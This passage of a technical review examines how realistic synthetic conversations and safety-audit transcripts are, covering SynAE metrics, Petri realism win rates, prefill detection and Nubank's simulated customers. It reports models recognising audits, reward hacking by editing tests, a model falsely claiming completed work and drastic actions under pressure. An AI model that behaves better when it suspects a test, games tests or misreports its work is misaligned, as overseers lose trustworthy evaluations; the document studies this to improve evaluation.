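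Missing sessions could also change the mix of failures. A developer can fix a small code error in an editor without telling the agent, but has to tell the agent to stop ignoring an instruction. Faulty code is therefore probably more common, relative to ignored instructions, than the table suggests.

### Equal correction density, different histories

Suppose half of all turns are corrections in both the real and the constructed set. In the constructed set, each turn's type is independent of the one before. In the real set, each turn repeats the type of the previous turn with probability 0.9, so users go through long stretches of trouble and long stretches of smooth work. The probability that a given turn starts a run of five corrections is

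constructed: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

real: 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%.

The two sets have the same correction density, but the agent faces sustained criticism about ten times as often in the real one. If an agent starts to cut corners or falsely claim success after repeated complaints, a test on the constructed set would rarely reveal it.

Comparing the density of corrections in each session, instead of the overall average, would show this difference. In the real set, about 7% of 20-turn sessions would have no corrections (0.5 × 0.9¹⁹), compared with about one in a million in the constructed set. But per-session density would not distinguish a session with ten corrections followed by ten smooth turns from one in which corrections and smooth turns alternate. To tell those apart, a tester has to look at the order of the turns, for example by counting how often one correction directly follows another.

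The order of turns also helps to explain why corrections cluster. Some developers complain more than others, and some projects are harder, so corrections would be unevenly spread across sessions even if each one had no effect on the next. To separate these differences from clustering within a session, the tester can shuffle each session's turns. A 10-turn session with five corrections has on average two adjacent pairs of corrections after shuffling. If the five came in a row, it has four. If real sessions consistently have more adjacent pairs than their shuffled versions, corrections cluster within sessions, and a constructed set should reproduce that clustering.

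Tang and colleagues found that failures cluster across sessions. After a session with a failure, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without a failure. Differences between projects could produce this pattern on their own, and so could unfinished problems that carry over. Either way, a tester who builds a long history from randomly chosen sessions will spread the failures too evenly.

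Labelling errors make clustering hard to measure, because each one can break up a run. If a classifier labels 79% of turns correctly and its errors are random, a true repeat probability of 0.9 will look like 0.63. Five consecutive corrections would then seem much rarer than they are, so a tester should check a sample of runs by hand.

### SynAE: comparing whole agent trajectories

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) compares synthetic agent trajectories with real ones. A trajectory is the complete record of a task, including the user's instructions, the agent's replies, its tool calls and its final output. The paper scores validity (whether the tool calls and output accomplish the task), fidelity (how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one) and diversity (how much the synthetic examples differ from one another).

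*ESDAE*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, is very probably an earlier version of the same work. Its abstract has the same four categories of metric, the same conclusion and much of the same wording, but covers only fidelity and diversity. This is an inference from the text, since neither work mentions the other, but the overlap is reason enough not to count them as two separate studies that reached the same result.

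| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Validity Rate | Share of examples whose tool calls or outputs accomplish the task, according to a judge model |
| Key Node Dependency | Whether consecutive messages are as closely related in meaning as in the real set |
| Attribute Match | Distance between distributions of features such as message length and subject |
| KNN-Precision | Share of synthetic examples that lie close to a real one |
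| KNN-Recall | Share of real examples that lie close to a synthetic one |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | Overall distance between the two sets in an embedding space |
| Tool Usage and Tool Call Number Match | Whether the agent uses the same tools in the same proportions, and equally many per task |
| k-Step Planning | Whether the same tools follow one another |
| Task Difficulty Difference | Gap in agents' success rates on real and synthetic tasks |
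| Ranking Divergence | Whether agents come out in the same order, with 1 for identical rankings |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of different examples, from 1 if all are identical |
| Attribute Diversity | How evenly examples are spread over chosen categories |

k-Step Planning would have caught the difference in clustering described above if the sequences had consisted of turn types instead of tools. It compares the probability of each next tool given the ones before it, so two sets with the same overall proportions can still fail.

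### Which defects the metrics detect

Wang and colleagues tested the metrics by damaging data in known ways. In one test, they masked a share of the words in each conversation and had a language model fill the gaps. In another, they replaced a growing share of the set with copies of a single conversation. The results below are for T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions. KNN-Precision and KNN-Recall are computed on the final outputs, and the Vendi Score on the conversations. The original set has a Vendi Score of 9.8.

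| Metric | 10% of words masked | 90% masked | 10% copies | 90% copies | All copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute Match (0 is best) | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| KNN-Precision (1 is best) | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| KNN-Recall (1 is best) | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Vendi Score | 10.8 | 25.0 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tool Usage Match (0 is best) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
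| Task Difficulty Difference (0 is best) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Ranking Divergence (1 is best) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A set of one conversation repeated 225 times gets a nearly perfect KNN-Precision and ranks the agents correctly. KNN-Recall and the Vendi Score detect the copying. But on a second dataset, BFCL, KNN-Recall for the user's requests was still 0.95 when 90% of the examples were copies. KNN-Recall only measures whether each real example has a synthetic one nearby, so a few varied examples can keep it high despite many duplicates.

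The correct rankings are weak evidence because the researchers compared only three agents. A random ordering of three agents matches the real ranking one time in six, and these three ran on models of quite different sizes.

Masking makes the conversations less like the real ones but raises the Vendi Score to 25.0. In a realism check, this increase is a mismatch, even though a tester who wants variety would count it as an improvement.

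In a third test, Wang and colleagues kept the instructions but gave some tool calls the wrong inputs. The Validity Rate fell in proportion to the number of examples they damaged. The fidelity metrics for tool calls can't detect this defect because they use only the names of the tools, so they treat a call that deletes the wrong file the same as one that deletes the right file.

A constructed history should have about the same Validity Rate as real sessions, rather than the highest possible one. Wang and colleagues designed the metric for test tasks, whose reference answers should be correct, but agents often fail in real use. In SWE-chat, only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. A tester who kept only valid trajectories would remove the failures that users correct. The judge model also makes mistakes, and it agreed only moderately with people on 100 examples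 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Simple text statistics can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues had a model generate conversations from zero to five real examples. Vocabulary overlap with the real set rose steadily from 0.39 to 0.68 as they added examples. But when they gave the model the same examples every time, Attribute Match was worse with five examples (0.88) than with none (0.75). The generated conversations used more of the real conversations' vocabulary but didn't reproduce their mix of lengths, cities and attractions.

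Small edits to real data can also make a conversation inconsistent. When the researchers changed the type of attraction in a user's request, from art to sport, for example, the next reply could still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts. The Validity Rate fell to 0.82. A tester who changes one requirement in a real coding session faces the same problem, because every later message, edit and test result may depend on the original requirement.

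The metrics also gave conflicting results for two sets of T1-style conversations that the same model, Nemotron, generated at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The higher-temperature set scored better on validity, cities, tool order, KNN-Precision and KNN-Recall, and nearly the same on Key Node Dependency. But one agent succeeded on 96% of the real tasks, 64% of the lower-temperature tasks and 30% of the higher-temperature tasks. Averaged over the three agents, the gap between real and generated success rates was 0.13 for the lower-temperature set and 0.32 for the higher-temperature set. A tester relying on the feature checks would have chosen the set that gave less accurate success rates.

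Wang and colleagues treat this case as evidence that SynAE captures real evaluation outcomes, because Task Difficulty Difference was larger for the higher temperature. But that metric is the gap in success rates, so it can't be evidence that the other metrics predict the gap. The "real" sets in all these experiments were published benchmarks with at most 260 examples each. Comparing constructed coding sessions with SWE-chat would be a harder test, and the attributes compared could include correction density and the rate at which corrections repeat.

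## Judge models comparing audit transcripts with real ones: Anthropic's Petri

SynAE mostly scores features its designers chose in advance, whereas researchers who use Petri show a language model a whole constructed transcript beside a real one and ask which is more realistic. Petri is Anthropic's open-source tool for checking how AI models behave in situations that rarely come up in ordinary use. A tester writes a short instruction saying what to look for, and a language model called the auditor turns it into a scenario. The auditor writes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. The model under test, called the target, writes only its own replies. Another model then scores the transcript for misconduct. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else, so one audit may have several branches.

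A Petri transcript is therefore a constructed history that grows during the test. A capable target may detect signs that the setting is artificial. If it behaves better as a result, the audit will make it look safer than it is. AI developers publish Petri results in their safety reports on new models, so the error would affect people who rely on those reports.

### The realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses the realism win rate introduced earlier to measure how recognisable these audits are. The researchers pair each audit transcript with several real ones in turn. They tell a judge model that one transcript in each pair comes from a test and the other from a real user, and ask it to rank the two by realism. An audit that the judge ranks above 5 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 20%. The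 researchers then average the win rates across audits. A judge that guessed at random would produce an average of about 50%.

Anthropic's researchers prefer comparing pairs of transcripts to two simpler measures. Counting how often the target says that it is being tested misses any suspicion the target doesn't express. Asking a judge to rate a single transcript from 0 to 10 produced mostly extreme scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. A judge comparing two transcripts has to choose which one seems more realistic, even if it is too suspicious of both.

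A pair also gives the judge two chances to spot a giveaway, so the earlier formula linking accuracy to total variation distance doesn't apply. In the best case for the judge, a fraction TV of audits contain something no real transcript does, and the same fraction of real transcripts contain something no audit does. The judge then guesses only when neither transcript has a giveaway, and half its guesses are wrong, so the win rate is (1 − TV)²/2. A win rate W below 50% therefore implies a distance of at least 1 − √(2W), before allowing for sampling error.

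A win rate above 50% doesn't indicate more realism than a rate of 50%, because a tester could reverse the judge's answers and usually identify the audit. In a later study, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked standard Petri audits above real transcripts in 66% of pairs, and improved audits above them in 83%. These rates suggest only that Haiku itself would not be suspicious of the audits.

### Real prompts, tools and code

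In a study published in March 2026, Kissane and colleagues tested whether real materials make coding audits harder to recognise. They gave the auditor a directory of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use, with an index and tools for copying from it. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

The audits tested for reward hacking, which here means changing the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code. In each of five scenarios, the target was told to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no correct code could pass. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario and compared the final branch of each with 25 real transcripts from the first author's use of Claude Code. The average win rate over the 50 audits was 4.6% with standard Petri and 32.8% with the real materials. By the formula above, the lower bound on the distance fell from 0.70 to 0.19.

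The judge's written reasoning suggests what improved. The judge described the audits as "too clean" much less often, and cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a large real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of than a small invented one. Codebases that closely matched the scenarios worked only slightly better than less relevant ones.

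The reward-hacking rate did not change significantly. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the estimates were very uncertain. This is weak evidence that realism doesn't matter. If the true rate were 20% in standard audits, it would have to rise to about 45% in the more realistic ones for a comparison of 50 audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The comparison is even weaker because the ten audits of each scenario resemble one another.

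Neither rate is also an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 hacks tests in real use. The auditor had instructions to vary the user's request if the target behaved well, and to stop once it had hacked. This is a sensible way to find failures, but ordinary developers don't keep rewording a request until the agent hacks the tests.

### Cues from the environment and cues from the task

A judge can recognise an audit from flaws in the simulated environment, such as suspiciously tidy project files, or from the task itself, such as a request to do something harmful. The task cues remain even if every file is real.

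To isolate the effect of the environment, Kissane and colleagues ran audits of three routine programming tasks, and the real materials consistently raised the win rate. They then tried a higher-stakes scenario in which the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it. The win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario to make it more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%, so it was mainly the task that made this audit distinguishable from real use.

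The comparison set for that scenario had 30 real transcripts: 10 from Claude Code, 10 harmful WildChat conversations and 10 WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The researchers also compared these real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 usually picked the harmful conversations as the tests and the Claude Code sessions as real, and the third group fell in between.

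This mistake can be a reasonable inference. As an invented example, suppose 1% of real conversations and 50% of tests involve a harmful request. If exactly one transcript in a pair is harmful, the chance that it is the test is

0.50 × 0.99 / (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50) = 99%.

A judge that always labels the harmful transcript as the test will be right in 99% of these pairs, but it will mislabel every real harmful conversation. Judges differ in how strongly they associate harm with tests, and Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Target models can also mistake real harmful requests for tests. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered such requests from WildChat, about 1% of the time they said they were being tested.

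A tester checking whether the environment is realistic should therefore compare harmful audits with harmful real conversations, so that the judge can't tell them apart by subject. Making the scenario milder would also raise the win rate, but the audit might no longer test the behaviour in question.

### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

Real system prompts and codebases are little help in ordinary chat, where the auditor mostly writes user messages. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real user messages for audits of sycophancy and saw no substantial improvement. A companion study instead gave the auditor a tool for writing user messages. The tool was a base model, a language model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Given many real WildChat messages, each with a short description, it wrote a new message to fit the auditor's description.

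When the judge saw only the first message of each conversation, the tool raised the win rate from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It did not improve the win rate for whole transcripts. The judge mentioned unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but kept citing the harmful scenarios and the unnaturally neat escalation of the conversations.

The judge's errors help separate these two complaints. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it again often cited harmful content but rarely a neat storyline. The storyline is therefore probably a real flaw in the audits, while some of the suspicion about harmful content would arise in any conversation about the same subject. The judge's stated reasons may not have determined its answer, so a tester would have to fix the escalation and measure again to be sure.

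As with the synthetic counselling clients described earlier, checking messages one at a time cannot detect this kind of problem.

### The order of the pair changes the answer

In spring 2026, Menon tested how much the win rate depends on how the judge sees the transcripts. This was not an exact replication, because the audits and real transcripts were new and the prompt no longer said that one transcript came from a test of the assistant. Menon compared ten audits with ten WildChat conversations about technical tasks, showing the judge each pair in both orders.

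| Judge | Rise in win rate when the audit came second | Average of both orders | Win rate implied by scoring each transcript alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30–43 points | 28–45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7–9 points | 4.4–7% | 0% |

Menon recommends showing the pairs in both orders equally often. That makes results comparable, but the average still includes an effect of order. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript as real in 40% of pairs, regardless of content, and judges the rest correctly. Audits then win 40% of pairs when they come second and none when they come first. The average is 20%, although a judge without this habit would have given 0%. If Menon's judges worked this way, half of each order effect would be added to the win rate without the audits being any more realistic. This would account for 15 to 22 points of Sonnet 4.5's win rate and about 4 points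 of Opus 4.5's, which is most or all of the win rate at the lower end of Opus 4.5's range.

The 0% in the last column comes from scoring transcripts one at a time, out of 10. No audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, so comparing the scores would give the audits no wins. This is compatible with Kissane and colleagues' finding that a judge scoring one transcript at a time labels some real sessions as tests, because a judge can rate real sessions too low and still rate every audit lower.

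The judges may have separated the two sets largely because of which real transcripts were chosen. Menon's audits were coding sessions with tool calls and high-stakes events, while WildChat comes from plain chatbots. The judges could have used either difference without noticing any flaw in the simulation. Still, when Menon made audits of these scenarios with the real materials from the March study and showed them to Opus 4.5 in the favourable second position, they won none of 50 comparisons. This small result is a reason for caution about the 32.8%, because a win rate from one judge may be a poor guide to what a stronger model would notice.

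### More computation and real agent software

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two further ways to make Petri audits more realistic. One is critique refinement, which uses more computation on everything the auditor writes. The auditor drafts its next action, a copy of the target model points out what seems unrealistic, and the auditor revises the draft. The copy then compares the versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and the winning versions were then compared in a knockout.

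The other method, DISH, runs the target inside real agent software: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. The target therefore receives the product's own system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders. The auditor still simulates the user and the tool results.

The September 2026 study used 149 scenarios for critique refinement and 24 coding scenarios for DISH, half of them rewordings of the other half. It measured win rates against 40 real transcripts, with the target model as the judge.

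| Target and judge | All scenarios: standard | All scenarios: critique refinement | Coding: standard | Coding: DISH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

For DISH, only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Using both methods gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding scenarios, but that rate was only 9% for GPT-5.5.

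Each row has a different judge, so GPT-5.5's low figures may mean that it is better at recognising audits, not that its audits are worse. Critique refinement also uses the same model to choose convincing versions and to measure success, so the audits may lose the flaws that this model detects and keep others. That is acceptable if the only aim is to avoid making this target suspicious, but success measured this way is weaker evidence that the transcripts resemble real ones.

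#### Effects on behaviour

Unlike the March study, this one found clear changes in behaviour. Petri's judges give each transcript an overall score for concerning behaviour, which the researchers rescaled to 0–1. On a subset of 50 scenarios, critique refinement raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.23 to 0.35. The scores for Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also rose, while GPT-5.5's fell by about 0.05. The targets also voiced less suspicion of being tested, and one researcher's ratings of the transcripts confirmed this.

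Critique refinement changed the audit scenarios as well as lowering the models' suspicion, so the results can't show whether the Claude models had behaved well because they suspected a test. For every target the researchers examined, the audits became longer and more gradual, with less pressure and less obvious harmful intent. In these refined audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't, and the longer tasks gave it more opportunity to do so. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the standard audits was drastic action under pressure, and the refined audits mostly removed the pressure. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the opposite changes in the models' behaviour to these differences in how they respond.

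The auditor also followed its instructions less closely. For GPT-5.5, the instruction-following score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. An audit that never reaches the situation it was supposed to test will look realistic but find nothing. The win rate still improved on scenarios where the auditor followed its instructions, so the drop in instruction-following explains only part of the gain.

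#### Choosing the best of several audits

A tester could instead use the extra computation for more attempts and keep the most realistic one. The researchers tried this by giving the auditor 235 turns, spread over several branches, instead of the usual 30. For Sonnet 4.6, the branch with the highest win rate in each audit averaged 25.8%, compared with 8.9% for standard audits.

Part of that gain comes from choosing branches that had the highest win rate by luck. When the researchers used half of the real transcripts to choose the branch and the other half to measure its win rate, the average fell to 17.6%. For Opus 4.8 it fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for standard audits. Anyone who generates many constructed states and keeps the most realistic ones should measure their realism with real examples that weren't used to select them.

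#### Repeating real tasks

To remove task cues, the researchers also gave the auditor the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had it recreate the rest. The judge compared each recreation with the original session, in both orders. Critique refinement raised the win rate for all four targets, and DISH raised it for three. But neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. These models can therefore recognise most audits from environment cues alone, even when the task is ordinary work.

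The same recreations did better when the judge compared them with all 50 real sessions. Standard audits of Sonnet 4.6 won 31.3% of these comparisons. The judge can probably compare environments detail by detail when both transcripts show the same task, but transcripts of different tasks differ in many ways that have nothing to do with realism. The choice of pairs can therefore change the win rate as much as a new method for building audits. The researchers also found cases where the judge preferred one transcript to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so a win rate doesn't place transcripts on a fixed scale of realism.

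### Small reference sets and short sessions

These win rates come from very small samples of real use. Menon used 10 real transcripts, Kissane and colleagues used 25 or 30, depending on the experiment, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used 40 for their main results. If 5% of real sessions are of a certain kind, a random sample of 10 has a 60% chance of containing none of them (0.95¹⁰). For 25 the chance is 28%, and for 40 it is 13%. Running more audits doesn't help, because every audit is compared with the same few real transcripts.

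The samples weren't random either. The 25 coding sessions came from one researcher, and the Claude Code sessions in the September study came from fellows doing AI safety research. Audits that match these sessions resemble the work of AI researchers, which may differ a great deal from other coding work, such as maintaining a company's payroll software.

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of long histories. The auditor had at most 60 turns in the March study and 30 in most of the September experiments, and many of those turns supplied tool results rather than user messages. The experiment with repeated tasks cut off each real session before the second user message. These win rates therefore don't measure whether a judge would recognise a constructed history of 200 turns, in which users return to old subjects, correct mistakes and contradict themselves.

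### Assistant turns that the model did not write

In a Petri audit, the target usually writes its own replies. Someone who writes a long history in advance also has to supply the assistant's replies and present them to the target as its own, which testers call prefilling. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when replies have been prefilled.

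The researchers also tested models on 500 transcripts of AI agents doing seriously harmful things, produced by a system called STRIDE. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a discriminator, sending them back for revision until they looked realistic enough. The researchers cut each transcript short, let the tested model continue it, and then asked the model whether it had written the earlier assistant messages. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said it hadn't.

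The transcripts had passed a realism check, but the discriminator in that check only judges whether some AI agent could have produced the text in real use. The tested model can also compare the text with its own habits. A genuine transcript from another company's model would pass the discriminator but could still look foreign to the tested model.

But the 88% has no control, because the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 behaving this way itself. The model may classify anything harmful as not its own. If it also did this for 80% of its own harmful transcripts, its accuracy on them would be 20%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on other models' text and on its own, would then be (88% + 20%)/2 = 54%, barely better than guessing.

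Harmless transcripts allow a proper control, and the results on them were mixed. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80% on programming tasks but only 52% on ordinary chats. With another, its accuracy on the programming tasks fell to 54%. GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on programming. Some models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages but did not show in its transcript viewer. Removing these tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers on chats by 24 percentage points. Testers should therefore inspect the exact text that reaches the model, since a feature check on the visible conversation would miss such tags.

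Models rarely mention tampering unless asked. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time, although Claude Opus 4.6 could distinguish replaced turns from original ones fairly well when asked (an AUC of 0.80). A model's lack of objection is therefore weak evidence that the history looked genuine to it.

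Foreign turns can also change behaviour even when the model doesn't identify them. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply in which Opus 4.5 appeared to prefer something it normally doesn't, such as a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. When asked, it recognised these replies as foreign only 9% of the time. In a further 28% of cases, it returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion. A constructed history that shows the assistant agreeing to something may therefore influence the model less than if it had actually agreed in real use.

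Inserted turns are harder to detect when they imitate the target's style. When the model writing the insertions first saw five of Opus 4.5's answers, detection fell from 9% to zero for complete replies and from 35% to zero for partly written answers. The target's tendency to return to its own preference fell by less, so better imitation does not fully solve the problem. A tester can check how much the prewritten turns matter by keeping the user's messages, letting the target write all the assistant turns, and comparing its later behaviour with its behaviour in the prewritten version. But the user's next message may no longer fit the new reply.

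## A bank's support agent: mismatched conversations, similar rankings

The audit studies had at most 40 real transcripts to compare with. A company that runs an assistant has far more. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,000 real conversations from Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, with 1,000 simulated ones, 250 for each of four deployed versions of one customer-support agent. The agent, Card Delivery, helps customers whose bank card hasn't arrived. It can look up the delivery and order a replacement.

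The simulated customers came from Snowglobe, a commercial product of Guardrails AI. Two of the preprint's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI and the other 14 for Nubank, which uses Snowglobe, so none of them is a neutral judge of it.

Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tools. The researchers also configured it with a separate set of 4,000 real conversations. It then generates customers, each with a goal, a writing style and made-up account details. The agent writes its own replies, and Snowglobe simulates the results of the agent's tool calls. For comparison, the researchers built a simpler simulator in which one prompted model plays the customer and another simulates the tool results.

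These conversations are much shorter than the histories a tester would construct to represent long use. But unlike most of the other studies, this one includes the same measurements on real and constructed conversations for several versions of a working product.

### Length and the eight-turn limit

| User's side of the conversation | Real | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median turns | 3 | 6 |
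| Median words | 19 | 111 |
| At most 2 turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| At least 8 turns | 10.6% | 25.2% |
| At most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words | 0.1% | 14.9% |

As in realsim, the simulated users wrote far more than real ones, even though the researchers had given the simulator real conversations to learn from. In 24.3% of real conversations, the customer sent only one message. Snowglobe's simulated customers keep going until they reach their goal or it becomes unreachable, so they probably give up less easily than real people do.

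The simulated conversations counted in the table's 25.2% all have exactly eight turns, because the simulation allowed no more. The median doesn't reveal this limit, because a limit above the median never changes it. For example, if five conversations would naturally last 2, 4, 6, 9 and 20 turns, a limit of eight shortens the last two to eight turns each. The median stays at 6, but the average falls from 8.2 to 5.6. A plot of the full distribution shows a spike at eight turns and nothing beyond it, whereas about one real conversation in 20 has ten turns or more.

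The limit also hides how long the simulated customers would have continued, so the true mismatch may be larger. It could affect the agent's scores too, because a conversation that stops at turn eight may look like one in which the agent failed to solve the problem. A tester can check this by raising the limit for a sample of conversations and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

### Experts did worse than a word count

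Seven of Nubank's experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with the latest version of the agent, without knowing which were which. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, an accuracy of 77%. The formula from the first section gives a total variation distance of at least 0.54, or about 0.40 after allowing for sampling error.

A rule that calls every conversation of at most 50 user words real would probably have done better. Across all four versions, it would correctly label 89.0% of the real conversations and 77.6% of the simulated ones, an average of 83%, which implies a distance of at least 0.67. The experts mistook 15 simulated conversations for real ones, but that is weak evidence of realism when such a simple rule can separate the two sets. They may have focused on what customers said and paid little attention to the number of words.

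### The same centroid, a different spread

The researchers also averaged the embeddings of whole conversations within each set to get its centroid. In the closest-matching version, the cosine distance between the real and simulated centroids was 0.035. As a control, they used 226 real conversations with the bank about other subjects. In all four versions, the simulated conversations were closer than this control to the real conversations about card delivery.

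That is an easy test, because any simulator whose customers ask about their cards should pass it, and the simpler simulator did too. Snowglobe was closer to the real conversations than the simpler simulator was in two versions, tied in one and farther away in one. The distance between two random halves of the real conversations would have been a more useful baseline. The choice of feature also matters a lot. The control's median of 20 words almost matches the real median of 19, so by length the simulated set looks out of place instead.

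Two sets of conversations can have the same centroid even if no conversation in one resembles any in the other. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and a conversation about a late card is (1, 0) while one about a stolen card is (0, 1). If half the real conversations are of each kind, their centroid is (0.5, 0.5). If every constructed conversation is an equal mixture of the two subjects, at (0.5, 0.5), the constructed set has the same centroid, and the distance between the centroids is zero. The sets can still be told apart by the average distance of a conversation from its own set's centroid, which is 0.71 in the real set and zero in the constructed one.

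A set can also be too spread out. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the simpler simulator's conversations covered a wider area than Snowglobe's and extended towards the off-topic control. Such maps distort distances, so a tester should calculate the spread directly or use a nearest-neighbour measure such as KNN-Recall.

### Failure scores across four versions

The third comparison checks outcomes. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the agent had failed in each of five ways, such as mishandling a request for a new card or giving an answer that was too long. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) had found four of these five judgments to be 73% to 89% accurate when compared with labels from Nubank's analysts. The failure score is the average of the five failure rates, so lower is better.

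| Version | Real | Snowglobe | Error | Simpler simulator | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | −0.077 | 0.453 | +0.045 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | +0.119 | 0.432 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | −0.025 | 0.379 | +0.016 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | +0.006 | 0.457 | +0.160 |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but swapped versions 1 and 3. The simpler simulator ranked version 4 last. Alcobaça and colleagues measure agreement in three ways. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.74 for Snowglobe and −0.09 for the simpler simulator. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Four versions make six pairs, and Snowglobe got five right, so its τ is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. The simpler simulator's τ is −0.33. The third measure is an average rank, where lower is better. It was 1.38 for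 Snowglobe and 1.62 for the simpler simulator.

Four versions are too few to establish much, although the paper calls Snowglobe's correlation high. There are 24 ways to order four versions, so even a perfect ranking would arise by chance one time in 24. Three other orderings have only one pair wrong, so a random ranking does at least as well as Snowglobe's one time in six. The correlation is no stronger as evidence. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so it would be 0.74 or higher 13% of the time.

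Version 4 came out best in 97% of resamples of Snowglobe's conversations, and version 2 came out worst in all of them. More simulated conversations with the same four versions would therefore probably give the same best and worst versions, but resampling can't show whether Snowglobe would rank a fifth version correctly.

### Ranking versions and estimating rates

A tester can use simulated conversations to rank versions of an agent or to estimate how often each one fails. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, treat correct ranking as a major criterion for simulators used in evaluation. Ranking is often easier than estimating failure rates. If a simulator made every version fail 20 percentage points too often, every estimated rate would be wrong, but the ranking would still be correct.

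To see when this helps, write the simulated score of version v as

simulated score = real score + b + eᵥ,

where b is an error that all versions share and eᵥ is specific to one version. Subtracting the scores of two versions removes b and leaves

simulated difference = real difference + (e₁ − e₂).

But the difference still contains the error specific to each rate, and if these two errors are independent, their variances add. In that case, the simulated difference is more accurate than the simulated rates only if the shared error accounts for more than half of each rate's error variance.

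*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) provides a case where it does. Six language models answered 60 opinion-poll questions as people from 12 countries, and the paper compares their average answers with real polls. About 65% of the variance of the error in this average was shared across countries. By the argument above, the error in a difference between two countries should be √(2 × 0.35), or 0.84, times the error in a single country's figure. The measured errors were 0.166 for the difference and 0.199 for a single country, a ratio of 0.83.

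Nubank's results don't fit this pattern. Snowglobe's four errors average only +0.006, so they have almost no shared bias to remove. Its errors average 0.057 in size for the four failure scores and 0.103 for the six differences between them. Five of the six pairs still came out in the right order because a ranking depends only on the sign of each difference. The real gap between versions 2 and 4 was 0.140 and the simulated gap was 0.253, a large error that left the sign unchanged. Versions 1 and 3 differed by only 0.045 in real use, and their errors differed by 0.052 in the opposite direction, which was just enough to swap them.

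The simpler simulator's errors also average 0.057 in size. A tester who compared only the accuracy of the estimated failure scores would have rated the two simulators equally good, although one ranked the versions almost correctly and the other did worse than guessing would on average.

A shared bias can also be corrected. When Zerhoudi estimated it from seven countries and subtracted it from the figures for the other five, the average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. Correcting Snowglobe's estimate for each version in the same way, using the average error of the other three, would raise the average error from 0.057 to 0.076. Anyone estimating a rate, as OpenAI does when it forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, therefore needs evidence that the bias is stable before subtracting it.

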